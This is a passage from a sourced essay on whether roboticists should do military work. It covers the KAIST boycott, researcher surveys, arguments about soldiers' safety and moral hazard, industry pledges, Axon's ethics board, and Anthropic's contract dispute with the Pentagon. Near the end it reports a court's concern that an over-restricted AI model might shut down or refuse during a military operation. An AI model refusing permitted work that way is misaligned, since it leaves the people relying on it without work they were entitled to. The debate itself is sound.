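In February of that year KAIST opened a research centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, a Korean arms company. Accounts of its purpose differed from the start. According to Common Dreams (2018), KAIST's announcement, which it later deleted, described AI for command decisions, algorithms for unmanned underwater vehicles and recognition technology. The *Korea Times* reported that the partners were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University* (Meyer, 2018) cites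 local reports that also mentioned AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters, with software due by the end of the year.

In Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell said that Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had each written to KAIST's president. As far as Russell knew, neither got a reply, and after two weeks Walsh proposed a boycott.

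On 4 April, days before a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, Walsh published a letter signed by 56 researchers from 30 countries, including Kuipers and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces the letter. The signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

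KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that the university had no intention of developing such weapons and would not do research "counter to human dignity". By 9 April the researchers had called off the boycott.

The episode is good evidence that well-known scientists can get a public promise from a university very quickly, but much weaker evidence that they stopped a weapon, despite the title of Hsu's article. Shin presented his statement as reaffirming existing policy, and if he was right, there was no autonomous weapon to stop. KAIST kept the centre and the contract. Russell said that "short of repudiating the contract itself, this was the best we could hope for", and that many signatories wanted to watch KAIST's work to see whether the declaration meant anything. Walsh told CNN that he still had "a few question marks".

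The demand was also narrow. Common Dreams quoted Walsh as saying that AI could do plenty of good, "including in a military context", and under the letter's terms KAIST could still work on submarines and command systems as long as people kept control of the weapons. The same threat might not work elsewhere. KAIST needed foreign colleagues to visit and co-write papers, but an arms company could probably do without them.

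Employees can also put pressure on their companies from within. After several thousand Google workers protested against Project Maven, the company said it would not renew the contract. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit a similar campaign at Microsoft with helping to reduce the company's ties with the Israeli military.

### How many researchers would refuse

Surveys suggest that many AI researchers would refuse to work on autonomous weapons but far fewer would refuse all military work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, conducted in September and October 2019, of 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% on surveillance tools and 6% on military logistics. Asked what they would do if their own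 organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to.

People in industry seem more willing to do military work. In *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States between March and May 2020. Asked about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and fewer than a quarter negative. The think tank RAND surveyed American software engineers in 2021 and received 1,178 responses. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the results of the two surveys. Most of RAND's respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised.

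Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) recruited 129 computer science students and graduates in Canada and the United States for the most recent survey, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, and report most results for the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated. Of these, 48% had no concern about the military using their labour, and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Pay ranked highest and ethics last among the six job-search considerations that the survey listed.

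None of these surveys sampled roboticists in particular, and response rates were low, at 17% for Zhang and colleagues, 4% for Aiken and colleagues and about 1% for RAND. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also give up nothing by stating a view in a survey. Abdalla and colleagues took students who had ethical concerns and told them about the relevant activities of companies they had applied to. Only 55% said that this made them less likely to apply.

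The students guessed that only 17% of people in their field were concerned about military use, but 30% of the students themselves were. This result could still encourage anyone trying to organise a refusal, because people who think they are nearly alone have less reason to speak up, and a public pledge can correct that mistake.

### What refusing costs

How much researchers give up by refusing military work depends largely on how much robotics research defence bodies fund. In *"Just Say No" to Drones*, Sparrow (2012) wrote that an exact percentage was hard to find, but that military organisations funded a significant amount of the research and "perhaps even most" of it. *Contemporary Research Trends in Response Robotics* (2021) ranks the agencies behind robotics papers from leading institutions between 1991 and 2020. DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Laboratory, all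 part of the American military, are in the top ten. But the strongest funder overall is the civilian National Science Foundation, and the list also includes three Japanese civilian funders and a Chinese one. The ranking is based on publications, so it doesn't show what share of the money comes from the military.

Some American universities clearly depend on military funding. Widder and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon, which has one of the best-known robotics programmes, gets 42% of its research funding across all subjects from the Defense Department. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite a figure of 95% for the department's share of federal AI-related funding in 2023. That figure covers AI, not robotics, and is based on the potential value of the spending, which may be far more than the government actually pays out.

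A tenured professor in Japan therefore gives up less by refusing than a doctoral student in Pittsburgh does. Sparrow recognised that some engineering students might have to choose between working on a military project and not entering the profession at all. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia expect more of senior researchers, who influence budgets and partnerships, than of junior ones, and they note that protest can be riskier for international students. Refusing may also become harder, since they report that Canada plans to increase defence-related research by 85% and that European governments are spending more.

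### Objections to refusing

Critics accuse refusers of free riding on safety that other people provide. Aiken and colleagues recount that Alexander Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, wrote in 2020 that a country has a duty to equip the people it asks to put themselves in harm's way. But most people, such as dentists, never work on weapons and are not accused of free riding. Refusers also pay the taxes that fund the army. The charge is more serious when a country faces a real attack and needs skills that few people have.

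Sparrow objected that the drones were killing people overseas in unjust wars instead of defending anyone's homeland, so his argument gives a roboticist in an invaded country no reason to refuse. Kuipers's rule would still apply, but it would be much harder to defend to the people living there. Russell compares AI researchers who reject autonomous weapons to doctors, whose profession forbids them to take part in executions. The comparison supports refusing a particular role, but it supports refusing all military work less well, because a country can do without executions more easily than without an army.

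Defence money has also paid for things that nearly everyone values. The science writer John Horgan, who once took a fee from a defence contractor for ideas on fighting terrorism, argues in *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?* that military funding has led to advances in health care, transport and communication. His favourite example is a 1968 DARPA grant that helped the political scientist Gene Sharp write about nonviolent resistance, which reportedly inspired movements against corrupt governments from Serbia to Egypt. This is a good reason not to treat every military grant as tainted, although a civilian agency with the same budget might have produced as much. But an individual researcher may have no such agency to apply to, and turning down the grant may mean that a useful project never happens.

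Some evidence supports the objection that refusal leaves the work to less scrupulous people. Bretl and colleagues note that Microsoft and Amazon were competing for the same kind of Pentagon contracts as Google, including work related to Project Maven. Some of the students whom Abdalla and colleagues surveyed said that if they turned a job down, the company would hire someone else. Whether that is true of a given project is partly a matter of calculation. It matters a great deal to someone who refuses in order to prevent harm, but less to someone who refuses to avoid complicity, since most people would not help with a wrong merely because a replacement was available.

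Scrupulous people who stay might also improve what the military does. In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, respondents who were positive about defence projects considered the chance to influence the department a compelling benefit. But Bretl and colleagues warned that the military can also influence the people who work for it. Survey respondents who had worked on defence projects were more positive about them than those who had not. They may have seen that the work was better than its reputation, or they may have got used to it. A simpler possibility is that people who already liked the military took the jobs. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

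## The case for building military robots

People who build robots for armies usually begin their case with soldiers' safety. If a machine could have checked a road for bombs and nobody built it, someone may have died who didn't need to. On this view, refusing military work can also do harm, although those who refuse never meet the people affected.

### The duty not to waste soldiers' lives

The best-known version of this idea is in the philosopher Bradley Strawser's *Moral Predators* (2010), an article about remotely piloted drones. Under Strawser's "principle of unnecessary risk", anyone who orders another person into danger for a good purpose must not expose that person to a greater risk of death unless the extra risk achieves something a safer method cannot. For example, a commander who has a working bomb-disposal robot needs a very good reason to send a person instead.

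Military robots can keep many people out of danger. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, cites news reports that by 2007 American forces had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and that these had neutralised 10,000 improvised bombs. Such bombs had caused over 40% of American casualties in Iraq. Without the robots, somebody would have had to approach each bomb, including the many that would never have killed anyone.

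Strawser's principle applies only when the purpose is good, so Sparrow, who thought the war in Afghanistan unjust, could accept the principle and still object to the drones flying there. The safer method also must not wrong anyone else, which rules out a drone that spares its pilot by killing more bystanders. Strawser was defending aircraft flown by human pilots on the ground. In 2015 he and two other philosophers, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, opposed autonomous weapons, arguing that a machine cannot act for the right reasons.

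The principle also applies more directly to commanders than to engineers, because it concerns which of the available tools to use. A state that sends people into danger may well have a duty to develop better tools, just as it has a duty to supply helmets, but no particular roboticist has to develop them. Strawser's argument therefore gives roboticists a good reason to do military work but doesn't oblige them to do it.

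That reason is probably most compelling in a country under attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until President Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026, announced an "Army of Robots" initiative that September. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* that it combines investment, local production and research, and aims to replace people on the battlefield. His goals are to have humanoid-like robots at the front within six months and to carry out an assault without infantry within a year, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*. The robots in his launch video were AI-generated.

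### Robots that don't panic

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is more concerned with civilians. He argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, even without being perfect. Lin and colleagues, who adopt Arkin's goal, think that behaving better than humans seems a low standard. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

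The argument depends on why soldiers kill people they shouldn't. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire at a car because waiting another second could be fatal. A robot can wait, since losing it costs only money. It also has no desire to avenge dead friends, and it can compare data from several sensors at once, whereas people under stress tend to see what they expect to see.

Arkin's group designed software called an "ethical governor", which sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon. It checks each proposal against rules taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders. The weapon may fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one order requires it. In one simulated case, the governor blocked an attack on enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery because the rules forbade attacks there.

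A simulation like this tests whether the software applies its rules correctly, not whether the robot can identify people correctly. On a real street, a man with a rifle might be a fighter, a guard or a farmer, and a rule against shooting civilians won't protect the farmer if the software has labelled him a fighter. Lin and colleagues admit that programming a robot to obey the law may be harder than it first appears. Panic is also only one cause of atrocities. Soldiers have calmly carried out massacres because someone ordered them to, and a robot given the same orders would be at least as calm.

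Much of the benefit Arkin describes doesn't require an autonomous weapon. A soldier who controls an armed robot from a bunker two kilometres away is in little danger and can also wait before firing. Autonomy adds speed and lets the robot keep fighting when the enemy jams the radio link, but these military advantages have little to do with fear.

Lin and colleagues also suggest that even unarmed robots could improve soldiers' conduct. The robots could record what soldiers do and report crimes to commanders, and soldiers who knew this might behave better. However, Lin and colleagues worry about how constant recording would affect trust within a squad.

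### Staying involved

The 2008 study is an example of what roboticists and ethicists can do by working with the military. The Navy paid for it, and Lin and colleagues write that they wanted to guide research on autonomous military robots responsibly, not to hold it back. Someone needed to look at the ethics, because Congress had set a target for a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, yet the Pentagon's 25-year plan for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics". Lin and colleagues write that robots might be hacked, that accidents might happen for which nobody is held responsible, and that leaders might go to war more readily because fewer American lives would be at stake. They do not seriously consider whether the Navy should stop developing the robots.

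The argument for engagement gained prominence in July 2015, when thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Evan Ackerman, a journalist at the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, replied that no ban could stop people from arming robots, because the technology would exist anyway. He thought researchers should work on making armed robots behave ethically. The same year, Arkin argued in *Communications of the ACM* that a ban could end research that might save civilians. He preferred a moratorium until the machines could meet a high standard.

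The strength of this argument depends on what work the researcher would do. Someone who measures how often a recognition system mistakes a tractor for a tank can give a commander a reason not to use it, and outsiders rarely get the data to do this. Someone who tunes a robot's leg motors under a contract has much less influence over how the army uses the robot. The argument also assumes that the weapons will be built anyway, but if the researchers who stay are the ones with the skills to make them work, their participation may be part of the reason the weapons get built.

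### Foundation and the Phantom

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, has built a business on the argument that military robots can save soldiers' lives. Its co-founder Mike LeBlanc called it a "moral imperative" to send robots to war instead of soldiers. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, imagines humanoids as a "first line of defense", according to NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers*. Foundation began in 2024 with robots for factories and warehouses and moved into defence during 2025. At least two employees quit over the change, a former employee told the local outlet Focal News (*SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields*, 2026).

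Foundation's military record is smaller than early reports suggested. In February 2026 the company said it had sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine for tests in carrying supplies and scouting. Many outlets repeated this, and Hiru News reported that the Ukrainian military was testing both. But the journalist Craig Smith, who travelled with the team, said the robots never crossed the border, and Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology agency, confirmed that no demonstrations took place, as Focal News reported. LeBlanc later wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo". Even so, in late November InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) still described lessons from the Ukrainian tests.

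The size of Foundation's Pentagon funding is also disputed. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* described a contract to test robots that would breach enemy sites and spare American lives. Focal News found no such contract with Foundation in federal spending records, only four contracts worth $3.22 million in total with its subsidiary Boardwalk Robotics. NBC Bay Area had earlier counted at least $18 million in federal data, according to *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (Abdullahi, 2026). The totals may differ because some include contracts that belong to partners or that Foundation acquired along with Boardwalk. The money is for research and trials, not for an order of robot soldiers.

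The table separates what observers have reported about the MK-1 from what Foundation says about its successor, the MK-2, which it unveiled in November. The details come from NewsNation, InternetUA and Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, which summarises a BBC visit.

| | MK-1, as reported | MK-2, as the company describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 20 kg | 91 kg |
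| Weather | No protection from water or dust | Protected from rain and dust |
| Power | No battery in the robot the BBC saw | Battery meant to last about six hours |
| After a fall | Cannot get up | Meant to get up by itself |
| Hands | Too weak and clumsy for demanding work | Wrists intended to help it fire weapons |

During a visit in July, the MK-1 had not managed to load mortar shells after 15 minutes of trying. Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology was "a decade or even more" behind what the market expects.

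Foundation's production plans have varied widely. Hiru News reported that Pathak aimed to build at least 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, while The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* gave a target of 50,000 by 2027. More recently, the founders spoke of 5,000 in 2027, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). In 2025, Foundation ordered parts for 100 robots from a South Korean manufacturer, which is now suing over unpaid bills.

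Foundation may not survive long enough to build any of these fleets. *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts CNBC's report that the company failed to pay its staff on 30 October, after lending Pathak $4.6 million. Pathak fired LeBlanc on 25 November, and LeBlanc sued him and the company a week later, accusing Pathak of fraud. The company gave embezzlement as one of its reasons for firing LeBlanc. Faisal (2026) notes in *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit* that no court has ruled on any of this.

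Foundation's poor management doesn't refute its argument for military robots. But if the duty is to protect soldiers, that is a reason to build whichever machine can do so soonest, and it need not be a humanoid. Scott Patterson, a former marine who also runs a robotics company, watched the mortar demonstration and told Focal News, "You just make an auto turret." Foundation's choice of customers is also a problem for its argument. According to Wilkins, Pathak has talked to the Department of Homeland Security about patrols of the Mexican border. Using a robot to stop migrants is coercive, and harder to justify than using the same robot to spare infantry from machine-gun fire.

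### How many extra wars would cancel the saving

Pathak told the BBC that hundreds of thousands of robot soldiers could deter war. Critics, however, think leaders start more wars when their own soldiers are not at risk, a claim known as the moral hazard of robotic war. Supporters of military robots can reply that wars would have to become much more common before the extra deaths outweighed the soldiers saved.

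The calculation is short. Suppose there are *N* wars in some period, each killing *D* people, and that civilians are a share *c* of the dead. If every army automates completely, only the civilians still die, which is *cD* people per war. Total deaths then rise only if the new number of wars, *N′*, satisfies

$N' c D > N D$, or $\frac{N'}{N} > \frac{1}{c}$

If half the people killed in wars are civilians, automation increases total deaths only if wars become more than twice as frequent. If three quarters are civilians, it does so once wars become more than a third more frequent.

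The civilian share of deaths varies widely between wars. Estimates for the 1991 Gulf War range from 8% to 17% of direct deaths, which would put the threshold at roughly six to twelve times as many wars. Estimates for the Kosovo War range from 73% to 84%, which would put it at only 20% to 40% more wars. These figures leave out people who die later because a war has wrecked hospitals and water supplies. Including them would raise the civilian share and lower the threshold.

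The result also depends on three assumptions. Both sides have to automate, each war has to kill as many civilians as before, and robots have to be as good as soldiers at telling fighters from civilians. To see what happens when these fail, let *s* be the share of the original deaths that still happens because some human soldiers keep fighting, and let *m* be the factor by which civilian deaths per war change. The threshold becomes

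$\frac{N'}{N} > \frac{1}{s + mc}$

The next table starts from a war in which civilians are half the dead and each army accounts for a quarter.

| What happens | Wars must multiply by more than |
|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 2 |
| Only one army automates | 1.33 |
| The war kills 50% more civilians, for example because one side attacks cities | 1.33 |
| Robots misidentify people more often, and 25% more civilians die | 1.6 |
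| Robots are more careful, as Arkin hopes, and 20% fewer civilians die | 2.5 |
| Only one army automates, and 50% more civilians die | 1 |

In the last case, automation saves no lives overall even if the number of wars stays the same, because civilian deaths rise by as much as soldier deaths fall.

Whether both sides automate matters most in wars between unequal armies. The war in Iraq after 2003 killed roughly 4,800 coalition troops, 35,000 Iraqi fighters and 100,000 civilians. If robots had replaced every coalition soldier and nothing else had changed, about 3.4% fewer people would have died. An increase of less than 4% in the number of such wars would have offset that reduction.

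The formula also treats every war as average. If leaders with robots mainly launch more small raids, it would take many raids to kill as many people as the soldiers robots would save in one large war. But a few very large wars account for most war deaths, so a raid that grew into a war between major powers could kill more people than decades of automation had saved.

### Whether robots make war more likely

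The moral hazard argument applies even if the robots work as intended. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers do. They still expect the weapons to make the world less stable, and more so as the weapons improve.

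Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry most about a strong country attacking a weak one. Soldiers' deaths turn voters against a war, so a government that sends machines instead can fight for longer with less opposition. The weaker side loses its usual deterrent, the threat of killing the invader's troops. The researchers expect some defenders to turn instead to terrorism, assassination and attacks on the stronger country's civilians. In the formula, this is the case where only one side automates and *m* rises, shown in the last row of the table.

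They expect more low-level clashes between equally strong countries, because sending an uncrewed vessel into disputed waters is a smaller decision than sending a crewed one. Each clash could escalate. They also worry that war crimes would be easier to hide with fewer soldiers and journalists present. Civilian AI researchers would also suffer if governments tried to protect a military lead by restricting what researchers could publish and whom they could work with.

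Defenders of military robots point out that the objection that robots make war easier to start would also count against body armour, which reduces casualties for the side that has it. Nobody wants armies to give up armour to make politicians more careful. The comparison supports their case but doesn't settle it, because troops in armour still die in numbers that voters notice, whereas full automation could bring one side's deaths close to zero. Leaders also have other reasons to avoid war, including its expense and the danger to their own cities. And fear of casualties sometimes keeps outsiders from fighting wars they should fight. After 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States was very reluctant to intervene in the Rwandan genocide the following year.

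Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not test their argument. The available tests are indirect, since nobody can run the same crisis twice with different weapons. In 2015 the political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke published survey experiments in which Americans were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops. That fits the moral hazard claim, but supporting an attack in a survey is very different from starting a war.

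Research on escalation is more encouraging. Erik Lin-Greenberg, also a political scientist, ran war games in which teams that lost a drone responded less forcefully than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Robots could therefore cause more clashes while making each one less dangerous, and neither the experiments nor this incident shows which effect is larger.

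When two similar armies both automate, the moral hazard would have to be very strong to double the number of wars, but in a war like the one in Iraq, even a weak effect would be enough. A roboticist who relies on the argument about saving lives therefore has better grounds for helping a country defend itself against an equal or stronger enemy than for helping a powerful country fight abroad.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that armies keep a significant number of people on the battlefield, working alongside the machines. This conflicts with the duty to spare soldiers, because it leaves some of them in danger partly so that their leaders will hesitate to use force. Strawser's principle does allow a risk that achieves something no safer method can. Restraining a government might qualify, although the soldiers would be risking their lives to restrain the government that sent them.

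## The case for civilian robots with limits on their use

Most robot makers keep building general-purpose robots for factories, laboratories and rescue teams, but forbid anyone to arm them. They neither refuse military work nor build for the battlefield. This seems like a small restriction. A walking controller has no harmful part for its author to leave out, but a robot carries a gun only if somebody attaches one. If a rule could prevent that, the robots could still do nearly all the good they do now.

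Roboticists who refuse police work can object that an unarmed robot can still follow people, film them and block a doorway. Those who build for soldiers can object that a country under attack may badly need armed robots. A more basic problem is that someone has to enforce the limits. Companies have tried pledges, ethics boards and contracts, while governments have tried internal policy and moved very slowly toward a treaty.

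### The 2022 open letter

In July 2022 a video of a robot dog firing a submachine gun spread online, and a month later a Russian company showed one carrying a rocket launcher at an arms fair near Moscow. Both machines looked like Unitree's. That October, Unitree, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics responded. In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, they pledged not to "weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support anyone else who did. Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, explained its own reasons in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*.

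The signatories also promised to review what customers intend to do with the robots, though only "when possible", and to explore technical features that would make weaponisation harder. They asked governments to work with them to promote safe use and prohibit misuse, and asked everyone else in robotics, including buyers, to pledge not to attach weapons to robots or help others do so.

The companies that made the pledge had a commercial reason as well as a moral one. They wrote that armed robots would damage public trust in the technology, and a company that hopes to put robots in warehouses and homes needs that trust. This makes the pledge more believable than a purely moral promise, at least while civilian customers bring in most of the money.

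The letter's signatories say they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. A signatory could still sell an army an unarmed robot that carries ammunition, or one that scouts a building for soldiers who then go in shooting. The omission of surveillance is odder, because the letter warns that people could use robots to "invade civil rights" or to intimidate others, but the pledge itself covers only weapons. The pledge doesn't define a weapon, so it is unclear whether the prison's pepper-spray dispenser would count. It also has no auditor and no penalty. KAIST faced a boycott in 2018, but nobody has comparable leverage over the six signatories.

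A few weeks later, in November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police kill with robots in extreme emergencies. The police had in mind ordinary bomb-disposal robots carrying explosives, which Dallas police had used to kill a gunman in 2016. The exemption for existing technology in the industry's letter could cover this use. After residents protested, the supervisors reversed the vote a week later, imposing a limit that the letter did not include.

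In 2023, Boston Dynamics and the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts backed a state bill to ban armed robots, with exceptions for the military and its contractors.

### Where Unitree's robots ended up

In May 2024 the Chinese army displayed a robot dog with an assault rifle on its back during joint exercises with Cambodia. The NZ Herald reported that the robot was based on a Unitree model, and the company's name was clearly visible on its side, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*. Unitree said it did not sell to China's military. No outside party has established how the army got the robot.

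Unitree's denial could well be true, because its Go2 robot dog started at $1,600 and an officer could have bought one without anybody noticing. If so, the company kept its promise, but the promise did not prevent military use. Boston Dynamics, which launched its Spot robot at about $75,000, can reasonably ask each buyer a few questions, but a company that sells cheap robots in large numbers through dealers can't, even if it wants to. American marines did something similar in 2023, when they fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that looked like a Unitree Go1.

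There is some reason to doubt that Unitree has tried very hard. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, found procurement records showing that Unitree sold its technology to universities that have supplied equipment to Chinese army units. Selling to a university is not weaponisation, and most large Chinese engineering schools probably have some military ties. But a company that carefully reviewed its customers' intentions would have asked more questions about these universities.

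The remaining evidence is weaker. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) linked an armed version of Unitree's wheeled AS2-W to military drills in Mongolia. But the state arms maker China South Industries also builds a "robot wolf", so the machine in the drills may not have been Unitree's. Millions of people may have seen a video of Unitree's G1 humanoids at shooting practice, but DW found that it was an AI-made fake.

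The Chinese army is clearly interested in robots of this general kind. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, a study based on Chinese-language military sources, found robot dogs in all the major formations of the Western Theatre Command, which faces India, and concluded that the army had moved beyond experimenting with them. *From Dance Floor to War* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that two days after the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the army's newspaper urged researchers to move new technology from laboratories to training grounds faster. A Chinese company that publicly refused to sell to its country's military would take a much bigger risk than an American company that did the same.

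Open Robotics was unusually frank about its own pledge, calling it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep ROS out of weapons under its permissive licences. It could not easily change those licences, since the standard definition of open-source software rules out licences that exclude a field of use. It could still promise to withhold its own labour and expertise from people who build armed robots. This can hinder a military team that is stuck on a hard problem, but a competent team can manage without the help.

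### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018, after employee protests over Project Maven, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The company also said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without either prohibition. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They proposed that companies and governments that share democratic values work together on AI that supports national security, among other things.

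The pledge had therefore lasted more than six and a half years, and it may have kept Google out of some contracts in that time. But the employees had won a promise that the company could withdraw by editing a web page, since no customer, regulator or court had any right to enforce it. Competition for defence work, and a political climate that favoured such work, may have been enough to bring about the change without any government demanding it in public.

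### Axon's ethics board

An ethics board might restrain a company better than a pledge because its members can object when the company is about to break its word. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set one up in 2018. The following year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so.

A drone with a Taser was a harder case. The board studied it for about a year and in May 2022 voted eight to four against even a limited police trial. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company had started developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. Axon had told the board shortly before the announcement, and members had urged it to hold back.

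Within days nine members resigned and Axon paused the project. The nine objected to the drone and also to the constant camera surveillance the school plan would need. Even the members who had been willing to support a police trial had considered a much narrower proposal than the school plan.

The board had no veto, so Axon could ignore its advice. Axon did benefit from the board's public reputation, and members could take that benefit away by resigning, but only once. A company that expects resignations can also choose its next advisers more carefully. No government had asked for the school drone, so the episode doesn't show how a board would cope with a police force or army that insisted on a product.

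### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

A contract looks stronger than a pledge or a board, because the customer agrees to it and a court can enforce it. The hardest test so far involved software rather than robots. Anthropic began supplying its AI model, Claude, to American defence and intelligence agencies in 2024. Its terms for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the Pentagon did with the model.

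With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, however, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

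In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (as the administration calls the defence secretary), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and indispensable. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do any business with it. Within a week, the government formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

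The Pentagon's case is stronger than some of its language suggests. Armies need to know that their equipment will work, and they answer to elected leaders in a way that a software company doesn't. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had suggested that officials could call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits, which would work poorly during a battle. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty", even if it is free to criticise the government and turn down its business. Anthropic replied that it had never tried to stop a particular operation and had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

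Two courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law at issue in that case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin found no sign that Anthropic would do so, and noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

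On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, applying a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read this law to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. The question, they wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no remote off-switch, but it shaped the behaviour of each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not use old versions for ever. The majority also gave weight to the "deeply sobering prospect" of an over-restricted model shutting down during an operation, a phrase quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

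Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive subversion and did not cover a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive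 rulings since 2018.

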